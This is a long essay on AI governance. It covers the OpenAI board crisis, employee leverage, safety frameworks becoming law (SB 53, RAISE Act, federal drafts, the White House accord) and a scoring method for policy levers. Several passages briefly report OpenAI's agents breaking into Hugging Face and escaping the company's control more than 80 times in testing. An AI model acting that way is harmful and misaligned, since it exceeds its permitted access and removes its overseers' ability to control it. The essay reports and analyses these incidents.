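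Whether that was bad depends on who would have led the race otherwise. Anthropic wrote the first responsible scaling policy, and developers who had never worried about catastrophe might not have written one. Still, the founders needed chips and investors as much as anyone else. Their beliefs helped determine who entered the race and when, but competition then limited how far they could act on those beliefs.

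### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders foresaw that financial interests might override the mission, so they gave a nonprofit board legal control of the company. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and their duty was to the mission ahead of any investor. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave almost no details. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo for other directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest the same day Altman was removed.

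Investors and staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for everyone. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

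The board still had its legal authority and could have kept Shear, but he would have run a company that had hardly any engineers and relied on Microsoft's computers. In Emerson's terms, the directors depended on the staff and on Microsoft, and neither depended much on the directors. The staff's threat was believable because Microsoft had the chips they needed to continue their work. If their only alternative had been a company without chips, fewer of them might have signed.

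Trust and loyalty mattered here as well as money. A law firm that later reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their decision. But since the board could not replace one executive, it would have found it very hard to stop a profitable training run.

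### What staff can refuse

The OpenAI employees were hard to replace and used that to get their chief executive back, and other employees have used the same leverage to ask for restraint. How much an employer loses when someone leaves seems to depend on when that person joined. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues used premature deaths to measure how losing a worker affects American startups. Losing an early employee left a startup smaller for at least ten years, by about as much as losing a founder, while losing someone who joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. One researcher leaving a large AI company may therefore change little, unless she joined early or many others leave with her.

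Google staff protested in 2018 when they learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

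The protesters had won quickly, though only about one employee in twenty signed. But Maven was small compared with Google's revenue of more than $100 billion a year, even if it might have led to larger contracts. The Pentagon also carried on with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the protest had much less effect on what the military could do than on what Google did.

Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. In 2022 the company took a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract, which it could do without breaking the pledge. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. He and his co-founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling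 DeepMind to Google. Hassabis still led DeepMind, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. Competition and the Pentagon's interest in AI had both grown, while the staff no longer seemed able or willing to penalize Google for a reversal.

Smaller demands can succeed even faster. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI said it would drop the terms and release former staff from them. The change cost OpenAI little money but made it easier for its former safety staff to speak publicly.

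*Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter of July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatures at its launch. OpenAI paused some of its training the next month, and Amodei published an essay with almost the same title in September. The letter may not have caused either, because OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave OpenAI and Anthropic reasons to act whatever their staff thought. The letter could still have made it easier for them to act. An executive who slows down has to worry that ambitious researchers will leave for a faster rival, and a long list of signatures suggests that many would stay.

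The letter may have contributed to the training pauses, but OpenAI was training its most capable models again by October. The access for evaluators has lasted longer, but a company can grant that without falling behind, much as Google could give up Maven. So far, staff have got the most when their demands did little harm to their employer's business, or when they wanted much the same thing as its investors, as at OpenAI in 2023.

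Researchers at several companies could in principle ask for more by acting together. Kaplan objected to pausing alone because a company that did so would lose ground to its competitors. If researchers at all these companies refused to work on a dangerous kind of training run, no company would lose ground to the others by giving in. But the researchers would have to trust strangers at rival firms to refuse too, and to keep refusing when their employers offered more money.

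## Whether promises lead to law or replace it

A law would bind all researchers and companies at once, so they wouldn't have to trust their rivals. People disagree about whether voluntary promises help bring about such a law. One hypothesis is that they do, because companies try out a practice and legislators later require it of everyone. The other is that promises hold off legislation, because politicians who don't want to regulate can point to them, and companies can use them to make any law that does pass less demanding.

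Dates and wording can help show whether promises lead to law or replace it. The first hypothesis is supported if a duty appears in company promises, later appears in a statute in similar words, and someone then pays a financial penalty for breaking it. The second is supported if bills fail or are weakened after companies make promises, and the people who block them cite the promises as a reason. Both could be true, since a promise might lead to a law and also keep its requirements low.

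### One duty, from company policy to statute

The duty to publish a safety framework and keep to it began as company policy in 2023. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 added a deadline and an audience but no penalty.

The European Union passed its law before settling the details. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce the gravest risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code write a framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The public lost some access to these frameworks, because a company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

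California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the heaviest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk), and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Employees who report dangers can sue an employer that retaliates.

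SB 53 left out the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A developer must halt only if its own framework requires it, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $30 million and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated smaller fines and removed the ban. Illinois' SB 315 concerns the same duty.

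A national version followed in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would make large developers hire licensed auditors and give them full access to records, staff and systems.

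| Text | Maximum penalty | Outside checks required |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies (from 2023) | None | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None | None |
| EU code of practice (2025) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
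| Federal draft (June 2026) | $1 million per violation per day | Audits every six months |

The federal draft's wording supports the first-draft hypothesis. It uses California's term "frontier AI framework", its $500 million threshold and its definition of a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did.

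The promises probably influenced what the laws required more than whether legislators passed any. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and no company had promised it. California's legislators were already working on a bill to require written safety protocols in February 2024, when hardly any developer had a framework.

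### The first attempts at enforcement

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable at hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with that rating, and that OpenAI didn't have them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

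California's lawsuit of November 2026 is the most serious case so far, but it is a poor test of the new law, SB 53. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Unfair competition includes breaking other laws, so the state might still use that claim to bring SB 53 into the case.

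SB 53 may not have clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the attack did neither. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, so the state might have been able to argue that the law applied. OpenAI seems to have seen a gap. In August it asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models in training for conduct that could break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

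The difference in penalties is large. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the penalties would come to $400,000. Eighty violations of SB 53 could mean fines of up to $80 million. (The court may count differently, and the state is also after OpenAI's profits from the conduct.)

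Florida's attorney general went further, seeking an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it has third-party oversight, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports. If courts grant such orders under general law, a state could get what the Seoul signatories promised without passing a law for it. No court has yet ruled on California's claims, so the last step in the first-draft hypothesis, a court holding a company liable for breaking a promise, has not happened.

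### The bill that shrank

SB 1047, the California bill introduced in February 2024, went much further than SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have let the attorney general sue when a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit.

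Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He didn't make the argument the second hypothesis predicts, that company promises made a law unnecessary. A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, that left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and audits.

SB 53, which matched what companies were already doing, became law, while the bill that demanded more did not. Downs and colleagues would call SB 53 a shallow law. Under the first hypothesis, this outcome can be read as evidence that existing practice made it possible to pass any law at all, and under the second, that existing practice limited what a law could require. I see no way to tell from two bills which reading is right, since a long industry campaign and a change in the governor's advisers could also explain the different outcomes.

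### Attempts to override the states

Other politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea came up again that autumn as a possible addition to the defence bill, 36 state attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025)).

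President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. But Farmer (2026) explains in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* that a state can keep enforcing its law until a court blocks it.

By late November 2026, none of the federal measures against state laws was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pressure may have worked without a statute in Colorado. xAI and the Justice Department sued the state over its 2024 AI law, and in May it replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

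Arguments for overriding state laws have mostly been about competition with China and the burden of complying with many different rules. The trade group CCIA claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. These campaigns show determined resistance to law, but they are weaker evidence that voluntary promises were the means of resisting it.

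The federal draft of June 2026 fits both hypotheses. It would have made the safety framework a national duty, with audits, and imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. The audits and the freeze would have expired together. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Turning a promise into federal law on such terms also prevents states from passing stricter laws.

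On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump could veto a bill that passed.

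### What the political money bought

People and companies with a stake in AI have also spent heavily on who writes the law. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state ones, raised $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. (Both totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).)

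In the November elections, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These results are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

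The most famous contest is also hard to interpret. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him, so the side with more AI money lost. Other politicians may still have taken his defeat as a warning.

After the victory in the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. This may be the clearest case so far of AI company staff affecting the politics of regulation. Both networks then stayed out of most close contests. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a count by The Intercept in which only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

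Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law, both won seats in Congress, but the results don't show that voters chose them for their views on AI. The president's party usually loses midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and a war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Still, opposing all AI regulation now looks politically risky. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question mentioned slower development as a drawback but did not mention China.

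### Do large firms write rules they already meet?

Critics call the companies' support for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture. The newsletter AI Central argues that the leading developers want laws requiring the safety teams, auditors and board committees they already have. Smaller competitors and developers of freely downloadable models would then have to pay for the same things. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar accusation.

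The state laws only partly fit this charge. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties, so it does little to keep out start-ups. The charge is more accurate in that the large firms set the standard at a level they could already meet. Most of the largest developers already had frameworks, so the duty to publish one added little for them.

Neither support for regulation nor opposition to it proves capture. If critics treat both as self-serving, no evidence could count against their claim. A fairer test is whether a company supports duties that it does not yet meet. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 doesn't clearly pass, because the company was already building the monitoring it wanted the law to require. A better sign would be support for strict, audited security for model weights, the area where signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored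 worst.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after the SB 1047 veto, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord has about 300 words. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

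- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the same controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the teams and auditors.

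The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord has no penalties. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers includes publishing a framework or an auditor's findings. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord Trump signed with industry leaders leaves open the possibility of legislation: as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). The White House was more definite in 2023, when it presented voluntary commitments as a step companies could take while it moved "urgently on regulatory action" (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments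 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)). Within weeks, Biden issued an executive order that required the largest developers to report their safety tests to the government. Those promises did lead to a binding rule, but one that the next president could cancel on his own, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

The accord looks more like a replacement for law than a step toward it. Several of its signatories had called for binding federal rules that September, and the accord requires less than they asked for. Much of the responsibility for that lies with the president, who did not want new rules, although the companies did agree to sign. The accord has not stopped states from acting. California sued OpenAI seven weeks later, and Newsom signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards at about the same time as the accord (CBS News' *California attorney general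 subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

CNA (2026) reports that the administration met the companies on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is weaker than a promise to do so.

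These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. An outsider can find out in January whether each company has named an auditor, although there is no fine for failing to name one. Meeting the dates would show that the promise was easy enough to keep, but would not by itself support either hypothesis.

The new Congress will provide a better test. The first-draft hypothesis would be stronger if Trahan's bill or a state law required the outside audit, let the auditor publish its findings and attached a penalty, and a company then changed something because of an audit. The replacement hypothesis would be stronger if opponents cited the accord as a reason to vote the bill down, or if Congress wrote the four layers into law unchanged and barred the states from requiring more.

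## How to weigh the two in a strategy

Anyone planning AI safety work has to choose what to support before knowing whether Congress will require audits or how long the chip controls will last. The choice also depends on the larger plan a policy is meant to serve. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* points out that people sometimes talk past each other about these plans. For example, both sides of the debate over export controls agree that chips are a bottleneck, but one wants to use the controls to limit China's computing power, while the other wants to drop them so that China stays dependent on American chips.

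### What whole strategies require

A complete strategy describes a safe end state and a way to get there. Some researchers call this a theory of victory, a term from military planning. The end state has to be very safe to last, because a 1% annual risk of catastrophe compounds to about 63% over a century. The route has to be one that people might take, which rules out asking every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow.

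Researchers have divided up the options in several ways. Delaney and colleagues distinguish their nine visions partly by how much governments are involved and how centralised AI development is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios: an international halt, an American national project, light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists the conditions under which each plan could work. The table combines these plans with two others. Parikh's names are in quotation marks.

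| Strategy | What it needs from power | What it needs from belief or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage ("dominance") | A large lead, or a small one that AI research soon widens, and secrets that rivals can't steal | A winner much more benevolent than its rivals, which later shares the benefits |
| Global moratorium ("relinquishment") | Control of large-scale computing power and ways to find secret projects | Rivals who believe each other's commitments and agree when to pause and resume |
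| Shared standards ("standardization") | Inspectors, and penalties that still work if one country jumps ahead | Governments willing to impose the penalties |
| Joint project ("coproduction") | Enough pooled chips to stay ahead of outsiders | Members who trust each other not to seize the project |
| Stronger defences ("immunization") | Defenders with better tools or more money than attackers | Companies and a public that choose to adopt the defences early |
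| Cooperative development | Regulators who can enforce rules, and a lead for careful developers | Developers that take safety seriously, and rivals that negotiate in good faith |
| Threat of sabotage | Ways to disable a rival's project | A shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack |

Strategic advantage depends on the winner's values more than any of the other strategies do, even though it looks like a pure power strategy. A moratorium may require the most physical control, despite sounding like a matter of promises, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improve. Some people think a permanent ban would eventually have to cover home computers. A pause of a decade or two might only require controlling data centres.

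The best strategy also depends on how hard advanced AI is to control and how soon it arrives. On one view, cooperative development is best if control is fairly easy and there is plenty of time, while strategic advantage becomes more attractive if control is easy but time is short. If control is very hard, a moratorium is best because it doesn't matter who wins the race. Critics reply that a moratorium can be worthwhile even if control is probably easy. If a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as a long delay, a pause that prevents it is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%. That argument is weaker if the pause might never end.

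A planner who can't settle these questions has some reason to start with cooperative development, because governments can later tighten the rules into a moratorium or begin racing, while an arms race is much harder to call off. But a rival could use the negotiations to catch up.

### Does seeking power backfire?

Most of these strategies require people who worry about AI to gain influence over governments or companies. In 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that this provokes resistance. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence over officials and companies, prefers to hire people who share its worries, and tries to prevent the release of some models and research.

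Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo thought this helped explain the criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the growth of a movement to accelerate AI, whose members rallied to defend freely downloadable models. He expected the problem to get worse as more people realise how valuable control over AI is, because some of them will be extremely good at winning power struggles.

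Ngo recommended work that is less likely to look like a grab for power, such as informing the public or designing safeguards against any one group controlling AI. He also thought officials' competence to respond sensibly to confusing events should matter more than whether they already worry about AI. And he advised people to leave gaps in their proposals. For example, someone who mainly fears the largest developers could leave freely downloadable models out of a bill. The bill might then be useless in a fifth of the scenarios its author worries about, but fewer people would oppose it.

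Critics answered that people who want AI to advance as fast as possible would oppose any rule that slows it down, however modestly its supporters behaved. Technology companies also had an argument against regulation that did not depend on what safety advocates did. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", and how Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Ngo replied that a movement organises more easily when it has an enemy, though he admitted that he could not think of clear evidence for this.

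The chip bills count somewhat against Ngo's argument. They would give the American government a great deal of power over a global industry, yet a House committee backed one of them by 42 votes to 2. Legislators seem willing to concentrate power when the target is a foreign rival. Ngo could answer that this power would go to the government and not to AI safety advocates, so it is less likely to provoke the resistance he described.

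Others replied that people without power get nothing done. They argued that if those who worry about AI avoid government jobs, someone else will take them, and AI companies won't show the same restraint. Some pointed out that Ngo's own employer was trying to gain far more power than any safety group, and he answered that people already expected this of companies. One critic doubted that legitimacy and general competence would be enough, because he thought success would require people with a rare combination of qualities to be in power.

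Ngo wanted people to count resistance as a drawback of seeking power, not to avoid power altogether. A group will probably meet less resistance when someone else will hold the power. A group that designs a chip-tracking system and hands it to an agency answerable to Congress should cause less alarm than one that wants its own members to decide which models are safe.

### Who would control the bottleneck

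Resistance is reasonable if the power is dangerous. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian lock-in, where a regime becomes too entrenched to remove, as a route to catastrophe alongside war, misuse and loss of control. Delaney and colleagues treat the concentration of power in a small group as one of three severe risks that a strategy has to address.

Plans built on bottlenecks add to this risk because whoever governs next inherits the controls. If the officials who blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 had also been able to switch off its chips, they could have threatened it with much more than the loss of military business.

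Concentrating AI development in one country would make a halt easier to enforce, but it could also frighten other countries. A commenter on *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expected most states to fear a rival with advanced AI more than they fear misaligned AI. Those states might see American centralisation as the main threat, so an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe could make war more likely.

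Leaving the bottlenecks alone would not spread power evenly either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. It describes open-weight models as a counterweight that requires strong defences. The realistic choice may therefore be between executives who already have much of this power and officials who would take some of it from them. In a democracy, voters can remove officials, but officials also command the police and the army.

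The design of a control can reduce the danger. A system that only reports a chip's location gives its operator much less power than a remote off switch does. If a switch is necessary, requiring several independent parties to approve its use would make abuse harder, although it would also slow the response to an emergency.

### Scoring three levers

Suppose again that a funder with $10 million must choose between chip tracking and company safety frameworks, but now has a third option of advocating for a law that backs the frameworks with audits and penalties. The funder could score each option by multiplying four numbers: its chance of adoption, its chance of holding under strain, the share of frontier development it covers, and the number of years it stays in force. A score of 1 equals restraining all frontier development for one year. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the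 method works.

| Lever | Adopted | Holds | Covers | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking rule for exported chips | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6 | 0.36 |
| Voluntary framework | 90% | 20% | 80% | 2 | 0.29 |
| Framework with audits and penalties | 30% | 60% | 70% | 5 | 0.63 |

The audited framework comes first even though it is the least likely to be adopted. Changing one number at a time shows how secure that result is:

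| Number changed | Assumed value | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting the audited framework | 30% | Tracking comes first below 17% |
| Chance that the audited framework holds | 60% | Tracking comes first below 34% |
| Share that tracking covers | 20% | Tracking comes first above 35% |
| Chance that the voluntary framework holds | 20% | It passes tracking above 25% and comes first above 44% |
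| Years that the voluntary framework lasts | 2 | It passes tracking above 2.5 and comes first above 4.4 |

Tracking would not come first even if the rule were certain to be adopted, because a rule for exported chips doesn't cover most frontier development. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the rule could cover at most the other 28%, minus the chips China makes itself. A rule can also cover less than it seems to. IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that American export controls do not clearly reach chips rented through the cloud, and that a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would close this gap. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips does some of what the bill would do.

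Evidence on whether voluntary frameworks hold is much weaker. The six promises that required OpenAI or Anthropic to give something up are consistent with companies keeping anywhere from about 4% to 78% of such promises, and the 44% at which voluntary frameworks would come first is well within that range. The 20% assumption reflects the worse record of promises that required a company to give up chips or time. How long promises last is also uncertain, since Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, while Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted more than six.

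Forecasters can estimate whether Congress will pass an audit law by counting likely votes and considering the president's veto. It is much harder to estimate whether the law would hold under strain, because no American court has yet penalised a frontier developer for breaking its safety framework. The top score therefore depends on an estimate that has little direct evidence behind it.

The best use of the funder's $10 million depends on how much it would change each lever's score, so the highest-scoring lever may not be the best choice. Better tracking tools might raise the rule's chance of holding from 50% to 60%, which adds 0.072 to its score. Help for company staff might raise the voluntary framework's chance from 20% to 25%, which also adds 0.072. The funder should then be indifferent between the two grants, even though tracking has the higher score. A grant for the audit law would do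 as much good if it raised the law's chance of adoption by about 3.4 percentage points.

The scores don't measure how much safer a lever makes the development it covers, or the harm a government could do with it. A framework that required nothing could therefore score very well if it lasted for decades. Someone who fears concentrated power should lower a lever's score to account for the possible harm.

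### Using the levers together

Multiplying these numbers separately for each lever ignores how the levers affect each other. A bottleneck is useful only if the people who control it are willing to use it well. The US government could have refused to license chip exports to China, but it licensed almost 880,000 chips. A promise is more likely to be kept if someone can check it. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it gave alignment research the computing power it had promised.

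Suppose a tracking rule also covered chips in American data centres and helped auditors find undeclared training runs. If this raised the audited framework's chance of holding from 60% to 80%, the framework's score would rise from 0.63 to 0.84. That gain of 0.21 is more than half the export rule's score by itself.

Tracking domestic chips could also raise the rule's own coverage above 35%, enough to rank it first. But it would let the government watch every large AI project in the country, which is what critics of concentrated power fear. A funder who supports the wider rule might also fund work on limiting who sees the records and what they may do with them.

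### How timelines change the choice

A lever has to be in place before the systems it is meant to restrain. Suppose voluntary frameworks start immediately, chip tracking takes a year to set up and audits take two. If only the years before advanced AI arrives count, the scores become:

| Advanced AI arrives in | Chip tracking | Voluntary framework | Audited framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0 |
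| 4 years | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 7 years or more | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

With these assumptions, voluntary frameworks are best if advanced AI is less than about 4.3 years away. But promises may be least reliable just before advanced AI arrives, as in the repeated-game models. If the chance that a voluntary framework holds falls from 20% to 10%, audits are better than voluntary frameworks when advanced AI is more than about 3.1 years away.

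Short timelines also make today's leaders more important. If advanced AI is two years away, the current heads of a few companies and governments will probably make the main decisions, so a funder may do more good by helping their staff and advisers than by building a new institution. If it is ten years away, many of those leaders will leave before then, and their successors may not feel bound by promises they never made. Legislators would have time to pass an audit law, and courts to enforce it. But China would also have more time to replace American chips. A funder who expects a long wait should therefore still want tracking tools ready while foreign buyers need those chips enough to accept being tracked.
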